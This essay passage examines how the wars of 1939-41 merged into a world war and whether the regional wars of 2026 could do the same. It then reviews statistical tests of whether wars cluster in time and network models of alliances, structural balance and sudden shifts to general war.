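Germany's defeat of France in June 1940 connected the wars in Europe and Asia. It brought Italy into the European war and left the French and Dutch colonies in Southeast Asia almost defenseless. Britain, which held Malaya and Burma, was fighting for survival at home. On July 26 and 27, according to WW2 Days, Japan's leaders decided to expand southward instead of northward and to seek an alliance with Germany and Italy. In September Japan took advantage of the German victory to help it win its existing war in China, sending troops into northern Indochina and cutting a Chinese supply route.

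### The pacts of 1940 and 1941

Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Tripartite Pact on September 27, 1940. Under Article III, each promised to help the others if a power not yet in the European or Chinese war attacked one of them (ibiblio, *Tripartite Pact*, 1940). Article V left their relations with the Soviet Union unchanged, and the United States was the only other great power still at peace, so the pact was chiefly a warning to the United States. It did not require Japan to fight Britain, or Germany to fight China.

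The warning failed. Brands argues that the pact instead helped convince President Roosevelt that the fighting in Europe, Africa and Asia belonged to "a single world conflict", as he wrote in 1941. The pact may have confirmed this belief more than it created it. On the day of the signing, the American secretary of state said that the pact did not substantially alter a situation that had existed for several years (*Statement by the Secretary of State*, ibiblio, 1940).

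The sides could still have formed differently. In November 1940 Stalin agreed that the Soviet Union would join the Tripartite Pact as its fourth major member, on conditions that included concessions in Finland, Bulgaria and the Dardanelles. Hitler did not take up the offer, because his generals had promised him a quick victory over the Soviet Union.

Japan and the Soviet Union signed a neutrality pact on April 13, 1941. Each promised to stay neutral if other powers attacked its partner. They also promised to respect each other's client states, Mongolia and Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Thompson (1941), in *Soviet-Japanese pact signed*, reported from Tokyo that Japanese observers thought the treaty secured Japan's northern defenses and expected a bolder policy toward the United States. The pact thus made war between Japan and the United States more likely.

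Germany invaded the Soviet Union ten weeks later. Japan considered renouncing its new pact with the Soviets, according to Wikipedia's *Soviet–Japanese Neutrality Pact*. But the Tripartite Pact did not require Japan to help Germany, because Germany was the attacker, and in July Japan moved into southern Indochina instead.

### The oil embargo and Pearl Harbor

The United States responded by cutting off oil exports to Japan, which had bought most of its oil from the Americans and needed it to keep fighting in China. The nearest alternative was the Dutch East Indies, but the sea route from there to Japan passed American forces in the Philippines. Japanese planners concluded that they would have to fight the United States to take the oil safely. The oil shortage thus led Japan, already at war in China, to attack the territories of three other countries.

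Zelikow writes that Japan was willing to bargain over Indochina but not to give up its control of China. Its government set a deadline for the talks of the end of November. Roosevelt considered a temporary deal that would ease the embargo at China's expense. His army and navy wanted such a deal to gain time, but he rejected it in the last week of November.

Zelikow argues that Roosevelt wanted to keep about a million Japanese troops busy in China so that Japan could not use them against the Soviet Union. If he is right, the United States risked a war in the Pacific partly to stop Germany from winning in Europe. He acknowledges that historians have given this motive little attention. The deal had also leaked and angered the public, Britain and China.

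On December 7 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and, within hours, the Philippines, Malaya and Hong Kong. Britain was now at war with both Germany and Japan, so the European and Asian wars shared a belligerent before Germany declared war on the United States. The table gives the date when each pair of opponents went to war.

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| China | December 9, 1941 | July 1937 |
| Britain | September 3, 1939 | December 1941 |
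| Soviet Union | June 22, 1941 | August 1945 |
| United States | December 11, 1941 | December 1941 |

Four of the eight pairs went to war within five days.

### Why Germany declared war on the United States

On December 8 Roosevelt asked Congress to declare war only on Japan. Hitler and Mussolini declared war on the United States three days later. Stein and DeHart (2021) credit these declarations with joining the Pacific and European wars. Britain was already fighting in both, but without the declarations the United States might have fought Japan for some time while only supplying Germany's enemies.

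The Tripartite Pact did not oblige Germany to declare war on the United States, because Japan was the attacker. The German foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, knew this and stalled when the Japanese ambassador asked for a declaration of war on December 8, according to History.com's *Germany declares war on the United States*. Historians have proposed several reasons why Hitler declared war anyway.

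One explanation for Germany's declaration of war on the United States is that the two countries were already fighting in the Atlantic. By the autumn of 1941 American warships were escorting convoys and had orders to fire on German submarines. On October 31 a submarine sank the American destroyer *Reuben James* and killed more than 100 men. According to *German declaration of war against the United States*, Germany had earlier ordered its submarines to avoid American ships whenever possible. On November 13 Congress voted to let armed American merchant ships sail to British ports, which would probably have led to more clashes in 1942. Germany therefore had less to gain from staying at peace than before. But Hitler had put up with such incidents for months, and in late October he still seemed willing to leave a war with America to "the next generation".

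Hitler also expected the United States to declare war on Germany soon. History Revealed's *Why December 1941 was the most important month* treats this as the main reason he declared war on the United States. Econlib objects that even an inevitable war could have come later or been less intense. It estimates at least a 5 percent chance that the United States would have delayed war with Germany for another year or more.

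For Hitler, declaring war on the United States first was worthwhile if the gain exceeded the loss from bringing the Americans in early, multiplied by the chance that they would otherwise have waited. If that chance was 5 percent, the declaration was a mistake only if the loss was more than twenty times the gain. Germany did gain from it, since its submarines could attack freely off the American coast from January 1942. But another year without American forces in the war might well have been worth twenty times as much.

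The timing best supports the wish to keep Japan fighting as Germany's motive. Japan asked Germany on November 20 to join a war against the United States. By Zelikow's account, Hitler agreed late that month, although the two governments had not signed an agreement when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A settlement between Japan and the United States would have left American forces free for the Atlantic. On December 11 Germany, Italy and Japan also ruled out such a settlement by signing a new agreement that none of them would make a separate peace with the United States or Britain.

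EBSCO's *German Declaration of War with the United States* adds that Hitler expected Japan to disable the United States quickly and then help him against the Soviet Union. The agreement is weaker evidence for this, because it did not commit Japan to fight the Soviet Union.

Hitler was also badly informed. His headquarters believed until December 18 that the Red Army was essentially broken, although a Soviet counteroffensive had begun on December 5. By mid-January he was wondering aloud to his circle whether the United States might win. Historians once tended to call the declaration of war irrational, but The National WWII Museum's *Hitler’s Declaration of War on the United States* reports that in recent decades they have explained it as a logical result of his ideology. Zelikow instead sees it as a careful calculation that turned out wrong. Ideology can explain why Hitler regarded the United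 States as an ultimate enemy, but his hesitation throughout 1941 fits Zelikow's account better.

### The peace between Japan and the Soviet Union

After December 1941 Japan and the Soviet Union were each at war with the other's allies, yet they did not fight each other until August 1945. Neither had the forces to spare for another front, because much of Japan's army was in China and the Soviet Union needed its Siberian divisions against Germany.

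To keep this peace, Japan and the Soviet Union each had to act against the interests of their own allies. About half of American aid to the Soviet Union, by weight, crossed the Pacific in Soviet ships, and Japan mostly let them pass even though their cargo was helping to defeat its ally Germany. The Soviet Union interned American airmen who landed on its territory after bombing Japan. Being on opposite sides did not by itself lead the two countries to war, as it had led Austria-Hungary to declare war on Belgium in 1914.

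The Soviet Union gave notice in April 1945 that it would not renew the neutrality pact. In the statement, reproduced in ibiblio's *Soviet-Japanese Neutrality and Denunciation*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov said that Japan was helping Germany and fighting the Soviet Union's allies. Both had been true for more than three years. The important change was Germany's near defeat, which let the Soviet Union move its army east. It entered the war against Japan for the gains described earlier, about eight months before the pact was due to expire.

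### Whether today's regional wars could merge

Brands argues that wars in Europe, the Middle East and East Asia could merge similarly. In his view, China, Russia and Iran all want to break an American-led order, and each helps the others simply by using up American weapons and attention. A war over Taiwan could mean war in all three regions at once, though he concedes that these wars might still not become one. He also notes that these states have no formal alliance like the Axis and have conquered far less than the Axis powers did.

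Zelikow, also writing in 2024, put the chance of worldwide warfare at 20 to 30 percent. He pointed out that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea cooperate more closely on weapons production than the future Axis countries did in the 1930s. Close cooperation did not merge the wars of 1941, so this comparison is less alarming than it sounds, and the lack of a formal alliance today is not very reassuring.

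The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. By late July the war had directly involved twelve Middle Eastern countries, according to Gideon Rachman's *Financial Times* column, republished in Búsqueda as *Ucrania, Irán y cómo las guerras regionales se vuelven globales* (2026). Rachman thought the conflicts in Europe, the Middle East and Asia were still largely independent but beginning to overlap. Ukraine had just struck an Iranian ship in the Caspian Sea, and Iran said a sailor had died. Ukraine said the ship was carrying military cargo, which Iran denied.

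If Iran had retaliated, Ukraine might have been at war with both Russia and Iran. Ukraine and Iran eased tensions instead. Toğa (2026), in *Caspian is no longer a safe rear area*, attributes this to ambiguity and considers the restraint fragile. Some belligerents may want their wars to merge. The Week's *Could the Iran and Ukraine wars converge?* quotes the analyst Trita Parsi, who thinks President Zelensky is trying to combine the two wars so that Washington will value Ukraine as a partner. Britain had a similar reason to welcome American entry in 1941.

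The clearest connection so far is through shared resources. The columnist Bret Stephens argues in Perfil's *Los 5 factores que conectan las crisis y amenazan a Occidente* that the United States and Israel have used large numbers of interceptor missiles against Iranian attacks, leaving fewer for Ukraine. The political scientist Paul Poast writes, in an article that UNIAN's *Конец мирного времени* summarizes, that Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised oil prices, which helped pay for Russia's war. He argued in April that the two wars already formed a kind of world war, because Russia and the United States were each helping the other's opponent.

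A *New York Times* analysis of November 30, 2026 defined a world war more strictly, as direct fighting between major powers in several theaters, according to UA.News' *The World Is Closer to World War III*. Fraza's *NYT попередила про ризик початку Третьої світової через війни в Україні* (2026) reports that Poast told the newspaper Russia and the United States were doing almost everything short of fighting each other. The article also describes a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships in the Libyan port of Benghazi on November 22, which widened the area of one war but did not connect it to the other.

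The wars had not merged by the end of November, judging by which countries were fighting each other. Russia was fighting Ukraine, and Iran was fighting the United States and Israel, but Russia was not fighting the United States, and Ukraine and Iran had de-escalated after one strike. North Korean troops had joined Russia's war, but this did not link it to the war with Iran.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 1941 pattern will repeat. Brands himself, quoted in Fakti's *NYT*, says that nuclear weapons discourage the great powers from full-scale confrontation. However, nuclear deterrence is strongest between Russia and the United States and does much less to prevent a war between Ukraine and Iran. Rachman notes that Trump's hostility to traditional American allies makes it hard to identify a united bloc on the other side. Brands also thought a war in East Asia would do the most to connect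 the other wars, but the region was still at peace.

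## Whether wars cluster in time

If one war makes others more likely, wars should cluster in time, with more crowded years and more quiet years than chance would produce. Researchers have looked for this pattern since the 1940s. The test requires only the dates when wars began, so it can cover centuries with poor records of alliances or military strength. However, wars can also cluster for reasons other than one war leading to another.

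### Richardson's test

Suppose that wars start independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance that exactly x wars begin in a given year is then

e^(−λ) × λ^x / x!

This is the Poisson formula, which also describes deaths from horse kicks and the emission of particles by radioactive material. Independence means that one war's outbreak doesn't affect the chance of another, and a constant rate means that a war was as likely to start in 1550 as in 1850.

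Richardson (1944), in *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, applied the formula to a list by the political scientist Quincy Wright, which includes civil and colonial wars. The list has 299 outbreaks in the 432 years from 1500 to 1931, or 0.692 a year. The expected number of years without an outbreak is 432 × e^(−0.692), or about 216. Multiplying this by 0.692 gives 150 years with one outbreak. Multiplying that by 0.692/2 gives 52 with two, then by 0.692/3 gives 12 with three, and by 0.692/4 gives 2 with four.

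| Outbreaks in the year | Years observed | Years expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | 216 |
| One | 142 | 150 |
| Two | 48 | 52 |
| Three | 15 | 12 |
| Four | 4 | 2 |

The differences are small but in the direction that contagion would produce. There were seven more quiet years than expected, and 19 years with three or more outbreaks instead of about 14. If the formula were exactly right, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 30 percent of the time.

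Richardson also measured bunching by dividing the variance of his yearly counts by their mean. This ratio should be about 1 if the Poisson formula holds, and higher if wars bunch together. It was 1.09, and chance would typically move it by about 0.07 either way.

A second list, which Richardson compiled himself, fits even better. It contains 63 conflicts that began between 1820 and 1929 and killed roughly 3,000 to 32,000 people each. None began in 63 of the 110 years, compared with 62 expected. The list leaves out every war that grew very large, so it offers little evidence about the wars that drew in the most states.

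### The misfit in longer blocks

Richardson also grouped the years in his yearly table into eight blocks of 54 years, though writers who cite the table mention this less often. The blocks contained between 16 outbreaks (1716–1769) and 54 (1824–1877). The variance was 3.56 times the mean, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. He rejected the Poisson formula for these blocks and concluded that the differences needed a historical explanation.

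The yearly counts can fit while the long blocks don't because the differences between single years are mostly chance. A slow change in the rate of war barely shows from one year to the next but accumulates over decades. If the rate drifts slowly enough, the ratio's excess over 1 grows in proportion to block length. The excess of 2.56 in 54-year blocks would then correspond to only about 0.05 in single years, too little for Richardson's test to detect. The table gives the same calculation for the other blocks.

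| Length of block | Ratio Richardson found | Ratio expected from slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 years | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 9 years | 1.54 | 1.43 |
| 27 years | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| 54 years | 3.56 | 3.56 (used to set the drift) |

If contagion lasted only months or a few years, the ratio would rise with block length at first and then level off, because longer blocks would contain more clusters but not larger ones. The ratio keeps rising up to blocks of 54 years, which looks more like slow drift than short-lived contagion. The drift could come from real changes in international politics, or from Wright having better sources for some periods than for others. It was not a steady trend, since the first 216 years had 143 outbreaks and the last 216 had 156.

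The yearly table also ignores the order of the years, so its counts could fit the Poisson formula even if all the years with many wars were consecutive. *The Distribution of Wars over Time* (Mansfield 1988) cites an example from Henk Houweling and J. B. Kuné, who studied a Correlates of War list of international and civil wars. The yearly counts closely matched the Poisson formula, but the wars did not arrive independently at a constant rate. For international wars alone, Houweling and Kuné could not reject the hypothesis that they did.

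### Why bunching does not prove contagion

A change in the underlying rate of war can look like contagion, even if no war affects another. In a hypothetical century, wars begin independently at a rate of 0.2 a year for the first fifty years and 1.2 a year for the next fifty. A researcher who assumed a constant rate of 0.7 would expect about 50 years with no outbreak and about 3 years with three or more. The century would actually have about 56 years with no outbreak and about 6 with three or more.

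The actual rate of war has changed too, although different counts show different trends. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, reports that wars between great powers averaged about one a decade over five centuries but became less frequent. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, count conflicts between pairs of states and find an upward trend since 1870. The number of states has grown a great deal since then, so there are more pairs that could fight.

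Differences between states cause the same difficulty. Houweling and Siccama (1981), in *War in the foreign policies of nations*, counted how many international wars each state fought between 1816 and 1965. Britain and France fought 19 each, while 77 of the 144 states fought none. Some states existed for only a few years, so a fairer comparison uses the 58 that existed throughout 1920–1965. They took part in wars 63 times in all. Of the 58, 28 fought no wars and five fought at least four. If every state had been equally likely to fight, about 20 would have fought none and one or two would have fought at least four.

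Some states may be more prone to war, perhaps because they are powerful or have hostile neighbors. Fighting one war may also make a state more likely to fight again. Either process can produce the same distribution of wars across states, the negative binomial. Statisticians had met this problem earlier with factory accidents, where a few workers had most of the injuries. Counting the injuries could not show whether those workers had always been at greater risk or whether a first accident had made them more likely to have another.

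### Adding past wars to the rate

A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971, represents contagion directly. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the chance of a new war is the same however many wars have just begun. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, gives the rate at time t as

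ν + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here ν is the background rate, tᵢ is the date of each earlier event, and g is how much that event still raises the rate, given the time since it occurred. Adding up g over all later times gives m, the average number of events that one event directly sets off. Those events can set off others, so the average cluster contains 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), events if m is below 1. If each war directly set off 0.2 others on average, the average cluster would contain 1.25 wars, and one war in five would have been set off by another.

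Under the model, Richardson's data also make strong, short-lived contagion between the wars on Wright's list unlikely, though weak contagion is possible. When blocks are much longer than the contagion lasts, the ratio of variance to mean approaches 1/(1 − m)², where m is the average number of other wars each war sets off. If each war set off 0.3 others within a few months, the ratio in three-year blocks would be about 2, far above the 1.06 that Richardson found. If each set off 0.1 others, the ratio would be about 1.2, and chance could easily explain the difference from 1.06.

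In a Hawkes model, a changing background rate can still look like contagion. If the rate rises for a decade but the model holds ν constant, it will attribute the extra wars to earlier ones. Researchers can let ν vary, but they then need many events to separate changes in ν from contagion. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) fits a Hawkes process to individual incidents of violence in South Asia, which are far more numerous than wars between states.

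### What later tests found

Davis, Duncan and Siverson (1978), in *The Dynamics of Warfare*, tried to separate contagion from differences between periods and states. They divided contagion into an "addictive" kind, in which a state's own war makes it more likely to fight again, and an "infectious" kind, in which one war makes others more likely to break out. They used pairs of states as their unit and split multiparty wars into separate pairs. They found positive infection for 1816 to 1965. The time until the next outbreak depended on the four previous intervals between outbreaks, which they took as a sign that the effect lasted for a moderate time.

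Jack Levy studied the great powers over a much longer period in *The Contagion of Great Power War Behavior, 1495-1975* (1982). In the related book *War in the modern great power system*, he reports that a war was most likely to begin while another was under way, and that the effect disappeared once the earlier war ended. If the cause were a lasting change in the rate of war, we would not expect the effect to end so promptly. In *The War-Weariness Hypothesis* (1986), Levy and Morgan found no evidence that fighting one war made a great power less likely to fight another in the following years.

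*The Epidemiology of War, 1816-1980* (Houweling and Siccama 1985) used a method that epidemiologists use to look for infection, testing whether cases that occur close together in time also tend to occur close together in space. Both the outbreaks of war and states' participation in war showed this pattern. If war becomes more common everywhere at once, wars will be closer in time but no closer in space, so such a rise is less likely to look like contagion in this test than in a count of wars per year. A change confined to one region could still produce the pattern without contagion. For example, the decline of Ottoman power could have caused several Balkan wars in quick succession even if none of them had caused the next.

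Infection may also have occurred mainly in Europe. Faber, Houweling and Siccama (1984), in *Diffusion of War*, found that war outbreaks in different regions between 1816 and 1980 were unrelated, and that only Europe had a pattern like an epidemic's. A test that combines all regions would tend to miss an effect confined to one of them.

Mansfield compared several lists of wars, which often disagreed about how many had begun in a given year. After removing any long-term trend, he found no significant relationship on any list between the number of wars that began in one year and the number that began in the next. The number of wars per year involving great powers on Levy's list was also consistent with the Poisson formula.

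The most recent of these tests reaches a similar result. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2018) and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) used the Correlates of War list of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The intervals between wars were consistent with a constant rate, because if the rate were constant, chance would produce a fit at least as poor about 13 percent of the time.

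Clauset also asked whether the relative peace after 1945 was unusual. He kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes on the list. In 62 percent of these simulated histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars, five being the number in 1940–2003. About 11 percent had a stretch as violent as 1914–39, which had ten large wars. He estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. These simulations don't test whether one war sets off another, because they keep the real dates and any clustering in them.

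With so few wars, a test can easily miss a real effect. For 181 yearly counts, Richardson's ratio would have to reach about 1.2 to be clearly different from 1. By the formula above, earlier wars could have set off roughly nine of the 95 within a few months without the test detecting it. Clauset suggests that the constant rate may be a coincidence, because Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

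### One war or many

Davis and colleagues found contagion, while Mansfield and Clauset found little sign that the rate at which wars begin varies over time. Much of the difference comes from how they count multiparty wars. By Vasquez's count, fourteen pairs of states were at war a month after Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. If wars between pairs normally began at a rate of two a year, the chance of fourteen or more in one year would be about one in 34 million under a Poisson distribution. Counting the same events as a single war would make 1914 an ordinary year.

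Richardson's count lay between these extremes. Wright's list gave the largest wars both as wholes and in parts. Richardson generally used the parts to make the wars less unequal in size, so he counted the First World War as five wars. Four years had four outbreaks each, including 1618 and 1914, when the Thirty Years War and the First World War began. Counting the First World War once would have removed only four of the 299 outbreaks, so the yearly fit does not depend on this choice. Counting every pair of opponents would probably have ruined the fit.

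Mansfield instead merged entries in one of his lists, which recorded pairs of states, to match the other lists. Eight pairs in 1866 became the Austro-Prussian War, and five in 1948 became one war in Palestine. This made the lists comparable but removed the entries that researchers studying how wars grow would want to explain. *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, in American Scientist, uses Richardson's phrase "thinginess fails" in discussing the difficulty of deciding what counts as one war.

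The choice of unit also matters for repeated conflict between the same two states. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 intervals between successive militarized disputes within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014. Very short and very long intervals were both more common than a single constant rate would produce. Okamoto and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because they pooled all conflicts instead of following each pair. But their own analysis combined the intervals from all pairs, and a mixture of pairs with frequent disputes and pairs with rare ones would produce many short and long intervals even if each pair had its own constant rate.

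Counting pairs of warring states shows contagion within a war almost by definition, because every state that joins adds at least one new pair soon after the others. This method therefore adds little to the direct evidence, described earlier, that allies and neighbors join more often than other states. Counting each war once hides this growth. Clauset's list records the Second World War as a single outbreak with 16.6 million battle deaths, so the states that joined affected its size but not the number of wars. The number of wars can therefore fit the Poisson formula well even if contagion within wars is very strong.

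The single-war count can test for contagion between separate wars, but the result depends on which wars the list treats as separate. The Correlates of War Project lists the Soviet attack on Finland in November 1939 and the war between Thailand and France in 1940–41 separately from the Second World War. Both were probably consequences of it, since the Soviet Union had just agreed with Germany on spheres of influence, and Thailand attacked French Indochina after Germany had defeated France. A list that merged them into the larger war would show less contagion between wars and more within them. Listing such wars separately may partly explain why Levy found that new wars were most likely while another was under way.

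## Models of how war and other shocks spread through networks

Network models represent how one state's decision to fight affects another's, which yearly counts of wars can't show. Each state is a node, each alliance or rivalry is a link, and a rule determines how a node responds to the nodes it is linked to. Economists and political scientists built some of these models to study war. Others come from research on fads, power cuts and bank failures, and their results apply only partly to war.

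### Which alliance networks could keep the peace

Jackson and Nei wanted to know whether any pattern of alliances could leave every country with no reason to attack and no reason to change its allies. In their model, one country leads an attack and can bring in any of its own allies, including countries that are also allied with the target. The target fights alongside those of its allies that have not joined the attack. The attackers win if

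M(attackers) > γ × M(defenders)

Here M is military strength, and γ is the advantage of defense. If γ is 1.5, attackers need more than one and a half times the defenders' strength. A country is vulnerable if at least one possible attack on it would succeed, and the basic model assumes that countries make any attack they would win. A network of alliances is war-stable if it meets three conditions:

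- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could make another country vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is necessary, because each partner would become vulnerable by dropping it.

The last condition reflects an assumption that alliances cost something to maintain, so countries drop those they don't need.

Suppose the world has three countries, A, B and C, each with a strength of 1, and γ is 1.5. If we ignore which country has which name, only four networks are possible, and none is war-stable.

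| Alliances | Why the network is not war-stable |
|---|---|
| None | A and B could form an alliance and defeat C (2 against 1.5) |
| A–B | A and B can already defeat C |
| A–B and B–C | A and B can defeat C, whose only ally is attacking it |
| All three pairs | Any two can defeat the third |

If γ were 2 or more, each country could hold off the other two without help. No alliance would then be worth maintaining, and the only war-stable network would have no alliances.

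Jackson and Nei prove that the same is true for any larger number of countries, however unequal their strengths. An alliance that a country doesn't need for protection isn't worth keeping. Suppose instead that country 1 needs its alliance with country 2, because without it some aggressor and its partners could defeat country 1. The aggressor can always recruit country 2 by offering it an alliance and a share of the spoils. Country 1 then loses its protector and the attack succeeds, so the network fails the second condition.

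The proof lets a leader attack with allies that are not allied with one another. If attackers must all be allied with each other, some war-stable networks exist, at least among many equally strong countries when attack has the advantage. Jackson and Nei chose the looser rule because it fits the record better. On average, 61 percent of the possible alliances among attackers were in force, and 33 percent of those among defenders. They also found no war between two cliques, meaning groups of three or more countries that are all allied with one another. They give the number of wars as 95, which is the complete list, but only wars with at least three countries on each side could have qualified, so the absence of such cases is less surprising than it sounds.

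Trade makes peaceful networks possible in the model. A country may keep an ally for its trade even if it doesn't need the ally's army, so the network becomes denser and each country has more defenders. Countries also lose trade by conquering a trading partner, which makes them less willing to attack one. Suppose all countries are equally strong, each does best with d trading partners, and an attacker's share of the spoils would not exceed the value of a lost partner. Peace is then stable if γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). This threshold falls from 2 when each country has three partners to about 1.22 when each has ten.

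### Whether trade or nuclear weapons explains the peace since 1950

The changes after the Second World War closely resemble the model's move from a world without trade to one with it. The average country had about four times as many alliances after 1950 as before, and they lasted much longer. Wars per pair of countries fell from 0.00056 a year in 1820–1959 to 0.00005 in 1960–2000. Part of that drop comes from the growing number of countries, which adds many distant pairs that were never likely to fight. Wars per country fell less, by about two-thirds, from 0.012 to 0.004 a year.

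War became rare before trade had returned to its 1913 level, which is a problem for the trade explanation. Jackson and Nei cite figures showing that exports were 11.9 percent of world output in 1913, 7.1 percent in 1950 and 11.7 percent in 1973. Their averages for different periods imply only about 0.0001 wars per pair of countries a year in the 1950s and 1960s. Jackson and Nei acknowledge that trade before 1914 was not enough to prevent the First World War.

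They also compared pairs of countries within 1,000 kilometers of each other between 1950 and 2000. Pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. But war interrupts trade, so the better test uses only the first year of each war. In that test, more trade is still associated with a lower chance of war, but the association is no longer statistically significant once the calculation accounts for repeated observations of the same pair.

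Other research on trade and war is divided, as *Militarism and globalization* notes in a short review. A study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, which Jackson and Nei discuss, found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely if they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many other partners presumably loses less by fighting any one of them. Trade may also be partly a result of alliances. *Quantifying dynamical spillover in co-evolving multiplex networks* reports that states were considerably more likely to start trading after forming an alliance than would be expected if the two events were unrelated.

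Nuclear weapons are the main rival explanation for why wars between states became rare, and they appeared shortly before the decline. Jackson and Nei reply that their proof covers nuclear weapons because it holds for any differences in strength and any defensive advantage. If every country had nuclear weapons, peace could be stable, but the model predicts that no country would have allies. In reality, few countries have nuclear weapons, alliances are numerous, and many non-nuclear countries live in relative peace.

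This answer is weaker than it looks because networks fail in the model when a protector changes sides for a share of the spoils. In the Cold War, that would have meant the United States joining the Soviet Union to conquer West Germany. Their rivalry made this very unlikely, regardless of how much the Americans traded with West Germany. If lasting rivalries keep protectors loyal, nuclear guarantees could have kept the peace with little help from trade. The proof also concerns only whether a fully stable network exists, and an unstable network might still have few wars. Mooney (2014), in *Matthew O. Jackson*, quotes Jackson himself as saying that changes in military technology can help to keep arrangements stable.

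### How friends and enemies sort into two blocs

Structural balance theory starts with lasting friends and enemies, which countries in Jackson and Nei's model don't have. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed the theory in the 1940s to explain people's attitudes to one another. Applied to states, it gives each pair a plus sign if they are friendly and a minus sign if they are hostile. A group of three is balanced if the product of its signs is positive, which happens when all three are friends or when two friends share an enemy. If two enemies share a friend, the friend is under pressure to choose between them. If all three are enemies, two of them have a reason to combine against the third.

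In 1956 Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary proved that if every pair in a network is either friendly or hostile and every group of three is balanced, either everyone is friendly or the network consists of two hostile blocs. To see why, put any state and its friends in one bloc and its enemies in another. Balance then requires states in the same bloc to be friends and states in different blocs to be enemies.

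In *Social Balance on Networks*, Antal, Krapivsky and Redner simulated how a network might reach balance. They picked unbalanced groups of three at random and changed one relationship in each, unless this would increase the number of unbalanced groups. If more than about two-thirds of the network's relationships were friendly at the start, everyone ended up friendly. If fewer than about 40 percent were, the network split into two hostile blocs of nearly equal size.

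Antal and colleagues apply the idea to Europe before 1914. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were partners in 1872, but Germany let its agreement with Russia lapse in 1890. By 1907 the alliances and understandings described earlier had divided the six powers into two blocs. Antal and colleagues remark that balance is a natural outcome but "not necessarily a good one". *Are Social Networks Really Balanced?* (2014) gives the six powers a balance score of 0.47 in 1872 and 0.55 in 1904, with a dip after 1890, and complete balance once the blocs had formed.

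The blocs were less firm than the score implies, since Italy later changed sides. The finding of complete balance also depends on treating Britain's understandings as alliances. Choosing six powers whose later alignment is known makes the history look more orderly than it was.

Oishi and Sakuwa (2020), in *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, tested the theory on all states from 1816 to 2009. They counted defensive and offensive alliances as friendly ties and long-running rivalries as hostile ones. For each year they compared the real network with 1,000 versions in which they randomly shuffled which ties were friendly and which were hostile. Before 1867 and after 1941, balanced groups were clearly more common in the real network than in the shuffled ones. In the years between, which include the start of both world wars, the difference was usually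 too small to distinguish from chance. In most years, unbalanced groups were also no more likely to break up or become balanced than chance would predict.

Their explanation is that Prussia absorbed several small German states that had been closely allied with one another, which removed many balanced groups at once. They infer that between 1867 and 1941 governments dealt with each other mostly over bilateral disputes and gave less weight to third parties. This conflicts with the account of Europe's two blocs, although a pattern among six great powers might not show up in a test of every state.

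Other evidence is also mixed. *Partitioning signed networks* (2018) used Correlates of War data on alliances and disputes and found no steady movement toward balance, although a division into two factions accounted for much of the structure. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that the evidence is strongest for small groups and weakest for entire systems, and that results depend on how researchers measure balance and what they compare it with.

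Unbalanced relationships can last a long time. Greece and Turkey have been rivals inside NATO since 1952, with the United States allied to both. Japan and the Soviet Union stayed at peace from 1941 to 1945 while each fought the other's allies. A weaker version of the theory treats three mutual enemies as stable, so it allows more than two blocs.

### A sudden change from peace to general war

Balance theory predicts who will be on which side better than it predicts when they will fight. *Analysis of a continuous-time model of structural balance* (2010) presents a model in which the strength of each tie changes continuously and two factions form from a wide range of starting points. One test uses 1939 data on 17 countries that took part in the Second World War. Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022) report in *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network dynamical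 system* that a model of this kind matched the alliances in that war well. They object that it has no state of ordinary peace, because ties grow without limit until there is either complete harmony or total war.

Their own model adds a second force. The tie X between two states changes at the rate

−β(X − X₀) + L tanh(αS/L)

The first term pulls the tie back to its usual level X₀ with strength β. X₀ reflects matters between the two states alone, such as a border dispute. In the second term, S is positive if the two states mostly share friends and enemies, and negative if they mostly don't. α measures how much third parties affect the tie, and L limits that effect.

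For N states in two equal blocs, with usual ties of +μ within a bloc and −μ between blocs, peace becomes impossible when α exceeds β/(4Nμ). With six states, β = 1 and μ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.083. Doubling μ, so that the blocs are more polarized in peacetime, halves the limit to about 0.042. Once war has begun, α must fall well below the limit before peace returns. If L is 6, it must drop from 0.083 to about 0.024.

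Between these two values, both peace and war can last, and a large enough crisis can push the system from one to the other. Morrison and colleagues studied five great powers before the First World War and looked for the crises that would cause such a shift with the least change in relations. The ties that actually set off the war needed to change relatively little.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that α rises when a challenger catches up with the leading power, or when leaders believe that attack has the advantage. This agrees with the earlier argument that belief in quick offensives spread the war in 1914. The model shows how a general war could come suddenly, but nobody has measured α for real governments, so it doesn't show that the war of 1914 happened this way.

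One of its predictions is easier to check. Near the limit, relations should take longer to recover from each crisis, which might serve as a warning. The Balkan crises don't clearly show this slowdown. The crisis over a Serbian port lasted for months in 1912–13, but the one over the Albanian border in October 1913 ended soon after Austria-Hungary's eight-day ultimatum.

### When one added link spreads a failure to everyone

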